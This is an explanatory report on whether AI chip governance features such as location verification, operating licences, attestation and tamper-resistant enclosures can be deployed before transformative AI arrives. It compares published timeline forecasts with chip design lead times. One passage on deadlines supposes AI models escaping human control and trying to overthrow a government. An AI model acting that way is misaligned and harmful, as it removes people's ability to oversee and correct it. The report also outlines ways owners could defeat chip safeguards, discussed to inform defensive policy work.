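# Whether AI chip governance features can arrive in time under short AI timelines

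## What AI chip governance features are and why their arrival date matters

An AI chip governance feature is a function in or attached to an AI chip that reports, proves or limits what the chip's owner does with it. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. Researchers usually call these features hardware-enabled mechanisms, or HEMs, and have proposed using them to catch smuggled chips, check that companies obey domestic AI rules, and verify agreements between states. Simple versions are already in use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which checks what chips they hold and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.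 Stronger versions, which would have to withstand an owner determined to defeat them, exist mostly as designs and early prototypes.

### Why compute is a point of control

Compute is the amount of calculation that chips can supply or that a task uses. AI developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern. Compute is detectable because training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because a seller can decline to deliver a chip. It is quantifiable because people can count chips and the operations they perform. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Nvidia dominates chip design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates manufacture,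 and the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

Most of these firms are in countries allied with the United States, so *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that a small group of governments could get a feature into every cutting-edge AI chip. The rules could also be narrow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a requirement on them would hardly affect phones or cars.

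The case for governing AI through chips has weak points that grow more serious with time. Regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Training may also spread across many locations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines on different continents, connected by ordinary internet. He also cites the scholar Milton Mueller's objection that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would mean controlling all of it. For now, that objection seems too strong for the largest models, since Barnett estimates that training one takes 10,000 to 100,000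 chips, which would be hard to hide, but it is more persuasive against controls on smaller models.

### The main features

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with a private key, a secret number unique to that chip, and sends it back while the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and using several servers narrows the area. An owner can delay the replies, but that only makes the chip look further away, and a regulator can treat any chip not shown to be outside a forbidden country as if it were inside. Tighter estimates rely on typical internet delays, so a faster private fibre line can make a chip look closer than it is. Keeping the key secret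 matters more. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who managed to read it could load it onto another device in a permitted country and move the real chip anywhere.

An operating licence is a renewable cryptographic permission that a chip needs to keep working at full speed. The manufacturer or a regulator signs a short message that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, then counts down the allowance as it works. Identifying the chip stops the owner from using the licence on another one, and the serial number stops them from using it twice. Ansari describes one design, from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance. Intel sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which lets customers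 pay to unlock functions of a processor they already have.

Such a licence depends on metering, which might count clock cycles, arithmetic operations or the volume of data moving to memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data centre chip, already has counters for several of these, but they are for debugging and performance tuning, and users can reset counters of this kind. A governance meter has to count only upwards and keep its value when somebody cuts the power. Metering is also useful apart from licences, because some laws use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and according to Ansari no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report.

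Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity, its software or its work, which another party can check. It could show how much computation a training run used, or that a developer ran a particular safety test on a particular model. The usual proposal is to do this inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the processor whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. A regulator could then check these claims without seeing the developer's code or the model's weights (its parameters). Attestation is harder for large training runs, which span thousands of chips, because a statement from one chip reveals little about the whole run and a dishonest owner can leave some chips out of the report.

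Some proposals govern the connections between chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would let a customer run ordinary workloads but not assemble a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

### What the features rest on

All of these features need firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that controls how it works and that the manufacturer can update after sale. If owners could replace the firmware, they could make a meter read zero, so manufacturers sign each version and the chip loads only versions with a valid signature. The root of trust, a small part of the hardware that the owner cannot alter, holds keys and checks everything loaded after it. Nvidia fuses these keys into the H100 during manufacture. CNAS proposes building on this by putting a hardened security module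 in every high-performance data centre chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, that licence was valid. Manufacturers could also repair flaws this way, since owners would have to install the patch to keep using their chips.

Similar technology is common elsewhere. It keeps unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The Clipper chip is a bad precedent. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s with a back door so that officials could listen to calls. It never caught on, and people who distrust governance features often cite it. Proposals for attestation try to avoid the same fate by limiting what the other party learns.

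The existing protections guard a chip's user against hackers and other customers of the same cloud, but a governance feature has to hold against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time. The owner can try to infer a key from the chip's power consumption, disrupt its checks with a sudden change in voltage, or cut and rewire its circuits with a focused ion beam. One defence is a secure enclosure, a sealed housing with sensors that detect an intrusion and wipe the keys or blow fuses inside the chip. Most research on such defences concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an enclosure for an AI chip must let out hundreds of watts of heat and allow technicians to replace parts that fail.

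Protection against tampering has two main grades. Interfering with a tamper-evident chip leaves marks an inspector can find. The design of a tamper-proof chip prevents interference. O'Gara and colleagues qualify this as prevention within the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker, so a chip might be tamper-proof against a smuggler but not against a state. Tamper evidence is easier to achieve but useful only if someone inspects the chip.

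Ansari nonetheless thinks this is the right standard for international agreements, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material. He argues that even a national laboratory could not rework thousands of chips one at a time. This is convincing for location checks, where every chip has its own key, so breaking one compromises only that chip. It is less convincing for limits on cluster size, because a few compromised chips could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate, a weakness O'Gara and colleagues raise themselves.

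### How much is enough

Whether a feature has arrived depends on what it is for. The relevant measure is coverage, the share of the compute in the installed base (all AI chips in use) that comes from chips with a working version of the feature.

For export control, governance features mainly need to cover chips sold abroad. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers evade the rules through shell companies. In one case that CNAS recounts, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Location checks that continued after the inspectors left would probably have exposed this. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening enforcement,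 and the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track their advanced chips. If the aim is detection, moderate resistance to tampering may be enough, since a chip will stop responding if a smuggler merely breaks the feature, and that alerts enforcers. Shutting down a chip after it has crossed the border requires much stronger resistance, because well-equipped laboratories may have it by then.

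Domestic rules are an easier case because the regulator can fine companies and send inspectors, and most firms have a lot to lose from getting caught. Barnett notes that a fairly small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of AI compute, so features there would cover most of it. Cloud companies' billing records already show much about who uses how many chips. Metering and attestation would help check the figures that developers now supply.

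An agreement between rival states is the most demanding use of these features, because each side has to worry about the absolute number of chips it cannot see. Suppose a country has N chips, a share f of them carries a working feature, and a forbidden training run needs R chips. The uncovered chips, (1 − f)N, must number fewer than R, so f must exceed 1 − R/N. With two million chips and a forbidden run that needs 100,000, coverage has to be above 95%. If better algorithms cut the need to 10,000 chips, coverage has to be above 99.5%. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that a cheating government could link up all its uncovered chips but could not make up for a shortage by training for longer. Coverage that is high enough for customs enforcement might therefore be useless for verifying a treaty. The features would also have to withstand a state's attempts to defeat them,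 at least until the next inspection. Ansari finds that the features a treaty needs most, such as on-chip metering and hardware off-switches, are among the least mature.

### Two dates

An AI chip governance feature arrives in time if it is strong enough and covers enough chips to serve its purpose before control over chips stops helping.

People often set the deadline at the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of that date differ widely, and it is only a proxy for when controlling chips stops working well. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a more concrete account. Training a frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest openly published models take up around a terabyte,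 small enough to copy easily, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Control over chips would therefore become much less effective once somebody had trained a model that was dangerous in itself or able to automate AI research, and would lose most of its remaining effect if the weights got out. That could happen before AI had visibly changed the economy. Governments could still try to monitor the running of models, but at far greater cost and with far more chips to watch.

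Barnett adds that governments may recognise such a point of no return only after passing it, so he recommends acting early. His recommendation follows if, as he claims, acting early is cheap. Ansari worries about another deadline, the point at which too many firms and countries make advanced chips for governments to insist on a feature. If that point comes before enough chips have the feature, coverage may never be sufficient.

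The "too late" claim is that, under short AI timelines (beliefs that transformative AI will come soon), governance features designed into the silicon will become widespread only after control has stopped helping. The reasoning is that these features reach only chips made afterwards, and those chips need years to become most of the installed base. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same reasoning to new chip factories, arguing that if AI advances fast enough, the location of the chips that matter is already settled.

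One reply is that firmware updates can bring weaker versions of some features to chips already sold. Another is that hardware can be retrofitted to chips, servers or data centres after manufacture. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests tamper-evident retrofits with occasional inspections as a stopgap, because highly dangerous AI could come before the full solution. Defenders of partial coverage answer that a feature in the largest data centres can be useful while most of the world's chips still lack it. Later chip generations may also still give leverage, either because transformative AI comes later than the short forecasts imply or because whoever has it will still need new chips.

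## When transformative AI is forecast to arrive

Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach some level of ability, and they choose different levels. The best-known short forecasts fall between 2027 and 2030, while one large panel of experts gives a midpoint of 2050. The gap comes partly from disagreement about the speed of progress and partly from the different definitions. Forecasters rarely predict when control over chips will stop helping, which is the date that matters most for chip governance.

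### The main forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, made 2027 well known as a forecast date. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians (the dates by which they thought arrival was as likely as not) were somewhat later.

The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, now forecasts several milestones separately. The first is the automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Both moved their dates slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo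 and Halstead, 2026). Brendan Halstead, giving his own figures for the first time, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

The dates moved much further in November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. The researchers concluded that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI's help with the research explained most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped progress up to about 1.7 times its historical rate.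 Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, and the forecasters warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

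OpenAI has a target in the same period: to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is a target rather than a forecast, but it can be adjusted using the record of past company predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that what company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which is far from certain, OpenAI would reach its target between March 2028 and September 2030.

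Forecasts for AI with broader abilities give later dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the 2027 scenario, gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He wrote this before METR's November report. In late July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) chose 2050 for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

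| Forecast | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, for the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Development goes as fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
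| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target, no probability given |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Written before METR's report |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Community forecast |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |

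The range "2027 to 2030" covers deadlines for several different milestones. Someone who expects an automated coder in 2028 and someone who expects AI to do most office work in 2034 may agree on nearly everything about AI progress.

### Which event is the deadline

Automated coding alone probably would not make chip controls useless. People would still decide which experiments to run, and experiments need chips. If programming took much less labor, chips might even limit progress more than before, and a government that controlled them would have as much leverage as before.

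Automated research is more serious. Researchers, human or automated, find ways to train a given level of ability with less compute, and a large automated workforce might find them much faster. A treaty would then need to cover a larger share of chips. In the earlier example of a country with two million chips, the treaty would need 99.95% coverage if a forbidden training run took only 1,000 of them. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights, and could then use them on chips that carry no foreign governance feature.

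How long chip controls would keep working after AI automates AI research depends on how quickly AI then improves. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes two views on the blog Planned Obsolescence. On the fast view, AI improves itself through better software and is far beyond human ability within months. On the slower view, this takes years because it requires automating the whole physical supply chain behind AI. If the fast view is right, the chips already installed are enough, and the deadline for controls comes within months of automated research. If the slower view is right, further progress would require many more chips, so controls on them would matter for longer.

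Chip governance features must arrive, at the latest, before AI systems that no state can restrain, because controls need someone able to enforce them. One country might get such systems first. Cotra points out that a six-month lead in AI could probably let a country impose its will on everyone else if it turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. The systems might also escape control themselves. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks that large numbers of AI models acting outside human control might try to bring down a government as early as 2027, and that they could succeed. Christiano is a credible source, since he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to run safety at the US government's main AI agency, but his date is an outlier. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community still expect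 such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

Automated AI research is therefore the most useful deadline for planning. Forecasters have defined it fairly precisely, unlike the loss of state control, and it comes early enough to leave some margin. Visible economic change would be a bad deadline because it may come much later than the capabilities that cause it. Alexander thinks it as likely as not that ten years or more will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, so a government that waited for mass unemployment could be very late. A government might not see automated research coming either, because public products lag behind the most capable models. The Indian Express reports that the models that sped up Anthropic's work were unreleased.

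Using these forecasts as deadlines is circular, because the AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, and one of the main uses of governance features is to verify an agreement to slow down. If states agreed to a pause verified by cruder methods, such as inspections, the deadline would be later, and features that had seemed likely to miss it might arrive during the pause.

### The fast view and the slow view

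The case for early arrival rests on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR's findings are the best evidence that the loop has begun. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and it expected no significant bottleneck. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for a previous model. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the trends in several ways and got dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. Past forecasting errors also support an earlier date, since Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had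 all expected slower progress than occurred.

Sceptics reply that benchmarks are much tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam found that AI used inside AI companies could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also says that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, and that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Alexander suggests that improvement could get harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer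 examples to train on, and that a worldwide shortage of compute around 2028 could slow progress more than he expects.

If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, Naam's 33-fold gap would close in about 20 months, so its size is less of a problem for the fast view than it looks. Slow growth is a better objection, but the evidence for it is only a few months of data from one company. Outsiders cannot check METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as commercially necessary and as a way to avoid helping others go faster. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating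 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The November forecasts therefore rely heavily on one partly undisclosed study of one company, though they could still be right. Zvi Mowshowitz follows these forecasts closely and thinks they moved in the right direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, absent a slowdown.

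### Why a spread of probabilities is better than a date

Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months. A chip programme takes years and cannot restart each time a forecast changes, so it has to make sense across a range of arrival dates.

Even forecasters known for short timelines give wide ranges. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. These forecasts are lopsided because AI can arrive only a little sooner than the short forecasts imply but could arrive decades later. Well-informed forecasters also disagree with one another, so anyone who holds a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are badly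 wrong.

Planning around a single date leads to bad decisions in both directions. Suppose a governance feature would be widespread by the end of 2030. Someone who planned around Alexander's median of 2034 would think it comfortably in time, although his figures imply about a 35% chance that it would be late. Someone who planned around 2027 would abandon the feature, even though it would be in time if transformative AI arrived after 2030.

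Two of the forecasts include enough data points to estimate rough probabilities for other years. The estimate for Alexander takes each year he gives to mean the end of that year and spreads the probability evenly between those dates. The estimate for Halstead spreads his 60% evenly from August 2026 to January 2030, then continues at the slower rate implied by his 2035 figure.

| Forecast | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
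|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten: AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | about 30% | about 35% | about 50% |
| Halstead, for the AI Futures Project: automated coder | about 40% | about 65% | just over 80% |

Both rows only approximate the probability of automated research. Halstead's row is for an automated coder, which would probably come first, so it is too high as an estimate for automated research. However, he made the forecast before METR's report, which moved his group's dates earlier. The group's November forecast implies a probability above 50% that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027. Alexander's row concerns a broader ability and also predates the report.

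The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would put all these numbers much lower. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists. Half of that probability, roughly 40%, falls before 2050, so the chance by 2035 must be lower still. The institute's comparison of forecasts with recent benchmark results suggests that its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which is a reason to give these figures less weight than the two rows above, but not to ignore them. The weight each arrival date deserves in a decision also depends on how much good a feature could do if AI arrived then.

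## How long a new chip feature takes to reach the market

A governance feature designed into an AI chip would probably take between two and a half and four and a half years to reach its first customers, from the day a chipmaker starts work on it. The full lead time, from the decision to have a feature until it runs on enough chips to matter, is longer because data centres then have to replace the chips they already own. Money and political will can speed up replacement, but it can't begin until the new chips are made, so the wait for the first chips sets a minimum for the full lead time.

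### From specification to first shipment

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines flexHEG, a proposed feature in which a small separate processor monitors an AI chip's work from inside a sealed enclosure. Nvidia keeps its engineering schedules private, but the paper cites reports that a major change to the company's chip architecture takes about three years from design to rollout. For a large chip made with the most advanced processes, rough durations for the individual steps add up to about the same total, though they vary a good deal between projects.

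Specification, when engineers settle what the chip has to do, takes roughly six months to a year. For a governance feature, they must decide what it measures, what it can block, who may sign its updates and which attackers it must withstand. Several of these questions are political. Engineers cannot finish the specification until somebody has decided roughly what the feature is for, because a limit on cluster size has to control the connections between chips, while an operating licence has to control the chip's own calculations.

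Design and verification take another 12 to 18 months. Engineers describe the circuits in a specialised programming language, and software turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires. Meanwhile, other engineers simulate the design to find mistakes before anyone makes a chip. This verification often takes more staff time than the design itself. Governance features are awkward to verify because a security flaw can stay hidden until somebody attacks it, whereas an ordinary bug eventually produces a wrong answer. The feature must also not disrupt honest customers, and Petrie and Aarne's requirements include that false alarms be rare and that the chip remain as reliable as before.

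At tape-out, the chip company hands the finished layout to the manufacturer. The manufacturer makes masks, which are stencils for printing each layer of the circuit, and uses them to build the chips on silicon wafers. Making the masks and fabricating the chips takes about four or five months. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory on a shared base, takes one or two more.

Testing takes a further six to nine months before customers receive chips in quantity. Engineers check the bare chip, then complete servers, then the firmware and customers' software running on them. If they find a serious fault in the silicon, they have to correct the layout, and the manufacturer has to repeat much of the fabrication. Nvidia had to change a mask for its Blackwell chips in 2024 because too few of the chips worked.

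Where a feature sits determines how much of this pipeline it must pass through. The cheapest of the three metering designs Ansari compares adapts the performance counters already in current chips and can rely mostly on firmware, which is quick to develop. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) roughly estimates that a firmware-only operating licence would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. FlexHEG leaves the main processor largely alone but changes the parts around it, including the circuit board and cooling. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the deepest change, which is to spread thousands of small security blocks through the processor. Each block checks for a valid authorisation and stops essential operations without one.

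These blocks would easily fit on a chip. Ansari reports that each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. But they sit among circuits that every customer depends on. They therefore have to go through the whole pipeline with the rest of the processor, and a mistake in them could disable the product.

### Why a new chip every year does not mean a new chance every year

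According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, Nvidia has introduced a new data centre architecture about every one to two years. It now aims to release one every year, but a feature requested this year could not appear in next year's chip because the company works on several generations at once.

The number of chip generations in development is roughly the time each one takes divided by the interval between launches. If a generation takes three years and Nvidia launches one every year, three are in development at once. The one closest to launch is in fabrication or testing, and the next is midway through design, with its specification settled. Only the most distant can still take on a major new requirement without extensive rework. Nvidia's public roadmap in 2025 extended to Feynman, an architecture planned for late 2028. By January 2027, Feynman's specification should be settled and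 its design well advanced, so a new feature would ordinarily have to wait for the generation after it.

People who work on chip policy sometimes say that designing an AI chip takes 18 months to two years. This is compatible with a figure of three years if the shorter estimate starts from a finished specification and stops before fabrication and testing.

With yearly releases, a feature that misses one chip generation waits one year for the next instead of two. But a government that wanted the feature in every leading chip would have to wait for the slowest company. Google, AMD and others have their own schedules, and a feature built for one company's processor may need substantial redesign to fit another's. Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate for adding changes to all leading designs therefore ranges from one to four years.

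### What the published estimates count

Most published estimates go back to a January 2024 CNAS report, which estimated that leading chip firms could provide adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of technical work. Much of the other technology needed already existed, so the main difficulty was making chips tamper-evident or tamper-proof. Ansari, writing in April 2026, repeats the CNAS range and adds four years for sufficiently wide deployment, which he also credits to CNAS. Together these come to five and a half to eight years, or between late 2031 and spring 2034 if counted from when he was writing.

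*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives later dates, with fully tamper-proof features widely deployed around 2032 to 2037. The author starts from an estimate of four to eight years for such features, attributed to CNAS, subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, and adds three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centres, counting from early 2026. For tamper-evident hardware retrofitted to existing chips, the author allows one to four years of development and two to four of deployment, which gives about 2029 to 2033. Waiting for governments to draft policies first would add perhaps another year to both ranges. The author considers these dates feasible with substantial funding and the chipmakers' cooperation, but not likely.

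The two readings of the CNAS report are hard to reconcile. The report considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Petrie and Aarne explain why the last two need different protection. Tamper evidence can deter a covert adversary, who wants to avoid getting caught. An overt adversary does not care about getting caught, so the chip has to disable itself before the attacker can get round its controls. The essay matches the three settings to firmware (which would take months), tamper-evident chips and tamper-proof chips. But the summary of the CNAS report gives a single range of 18 months to 4 years for both tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing.

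One possible explanation is that the four to eight years already include some deployment, since Ansari's combined figure has the same upper end. In that case the essay counts deployment twice. If development took 18 months to 4 years and replacing chips still took three to five years, the essay's method would put wide deployment between mid-2030 and early 2035. Alternatively, the shorter range may describe the tamper-evident case, and the summary may conflate the two.

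The readings nearly agree for tamper-evident chips, so 18 months to 4 years is a reasonable estimate of development time. For chips that have to survive an openly hostile state, four years looks closer to the optimistic end. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited. It points out that any enclosure for an AI chip has to deal with heat and let very fast data connections through its wall.

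Two other estimates include deployment. Petrie and Aarne estimate a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, which includes their one to four years of design changes. The rest is the time new chips take to displace old ones from frontier AI development, which they estimate at 2.7 to 3.9 years from launch using data from the research institute Epoch AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a shorter estimate of two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time to saturate the stock of compute. It estimates one to three years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing hardware.

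| Estimate | What it includes | Time needed | Result if work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Technical work by leading chip firms | 18 months to 4 years | Mid-2028 to start of 2031 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | New chips, including saturation of the stock | 2 to 5 years | Start of 2029 to start of 2032 |
| Petrie and Aarne | Changes to all leading designs, then displacement of older chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Autumn 2030 to late 2034 |
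| Ansari, following CNAS | Research and development, then wide deployment | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to start of 2035 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-proof chips in all major data centres | 6 to 12 years | Start of 2033 to start of 2039 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-evident retrofits | 3 to 8 years | Start of 2030 to start of 2035 |

The overlap between these ranges is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ansari and the essay both start from the CNAS report, and Onni Aarne co-wrote both that report and the flexHEG study. Nobody has published an estimate based on a chipmaker's own schedule. The two-year lower end in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is hard to reconcile with a three-year architecture cycle, unless engineers could add the feature to a chip already in design and the new chips then far outnumbered the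 old ones almost at once.

### A calendar for a project begun in January 2027

Suppose a chipmaker begins work in January 2027 on a tamper-evident governance feature for its main processor. The fast case uses the shortest estimated time for each step and assumes nothing goes wrong. The slow case uses the longest estimated time for each step and assumes that testing finds one flaw in the silicon, and that correcting it, remaking the chip and retesting it takes eight months.

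| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | January to June 2027 | January to December 2027 |
| Design and verification, ending in tape-out | July 2027 to June 2028 | January 2028 to June 2029 |
| Masks and fabrication | July to October 2028 | July to November 2029 |
| Packaging | November 2028 | December 2029 to January 2030 |
| Testing | December 2028 to May 2029 | February to October 2030 |
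| Correction and second production run | None | November 2030 to June 2031 |
| First shipment | June 2029 | July 2031 |

If the new chips then displaced older ones from frontier development at the pace Petrie and Aarne expect, the feature would be widespread there by early 2032 in the fast case and by mid-2035 in the slow one. Both dates depend on the chipmaker putting the feature in everything it sells from the first shipment, and on rival chipmakers keeping up.

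Whether these dates are soon enough depends on which forecast is right. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast in their November 2026 update, the engineers will have at most a specification and part of a design. Halstead's August figures, spread evenly between the dates he gave, imply about a one in three chance that the automated coder will not have arrived by early 2032, and a less than one in five chance that it will not have arrived by mid-2035. Scott Alexander's figures, treated the same way, imply about a 60% chance that AI will not yet be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs when the fast case finishes, and about a 50% chance when the slow case finishes.

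If the project runs three years late, the chance that the feature arrives in time falls by only about ten percentage points under Alexander's forecast, because he spreads the probability of AI's arrival thinly over the 2030s. Under Halstead's forecast, the same delay removes nearly half of the remaining chance. Speed matters most to people who think AI will probably arrive early but are unsure how early.

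### What a crash programme could overlap

In this timeline, each step starts after the previous one ends, as it would if a company treated the feature as an ordinary product requirement. A government that treated the feature as an emergency could run some steps at the same time.

Much of the specification could wait. CNAS proposes a security module whose firmware could enforce whatever rules apply at the time, and governments need not use a feature as soon as chips have it. FlexHEG works in a similar way, with updates that take effect only if enough of the agreed parties approve them. Engineers could start once they knew what the module had to observe and what it had to be able to block, and governments could settle the thresholds while the chip was in production. But no update can give a module access to signals that the designers never connected to it, so a hurried hardware decision could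 rule out some later uses.

The design of the module could also overlap with the design of the chip. Chip companies routinely buy finished circuit blocks from outside suppliers and build them into their own processors, and they could do the same with a security block. CNAS recommends that academic and commercial laboratories develop some of the parts that would benefit from a common standard, such as enclosures, for chip companies to integrate later. A separate governance processor would be easier still. It needs far less performance than the AI chip, so manufacturers could make it with older processes that are in less demand. Companies could add it to a new generation's circuit board well after the main processor's design was final, though this would be somewhat less secure.

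Verification cannot be shortened as much. More engineers and simulation can find bugs faster, but every correction must be checked against the rest of the chip, and that checking cannot finish before the design does. Security testing has the same problem. Researchers could start attacking the protections on today's chips immediately, and CNAS proposes a public prize for finding flaws in them. They would learn a lot, but they cannot attack the finished enclosure until somebody has built it.

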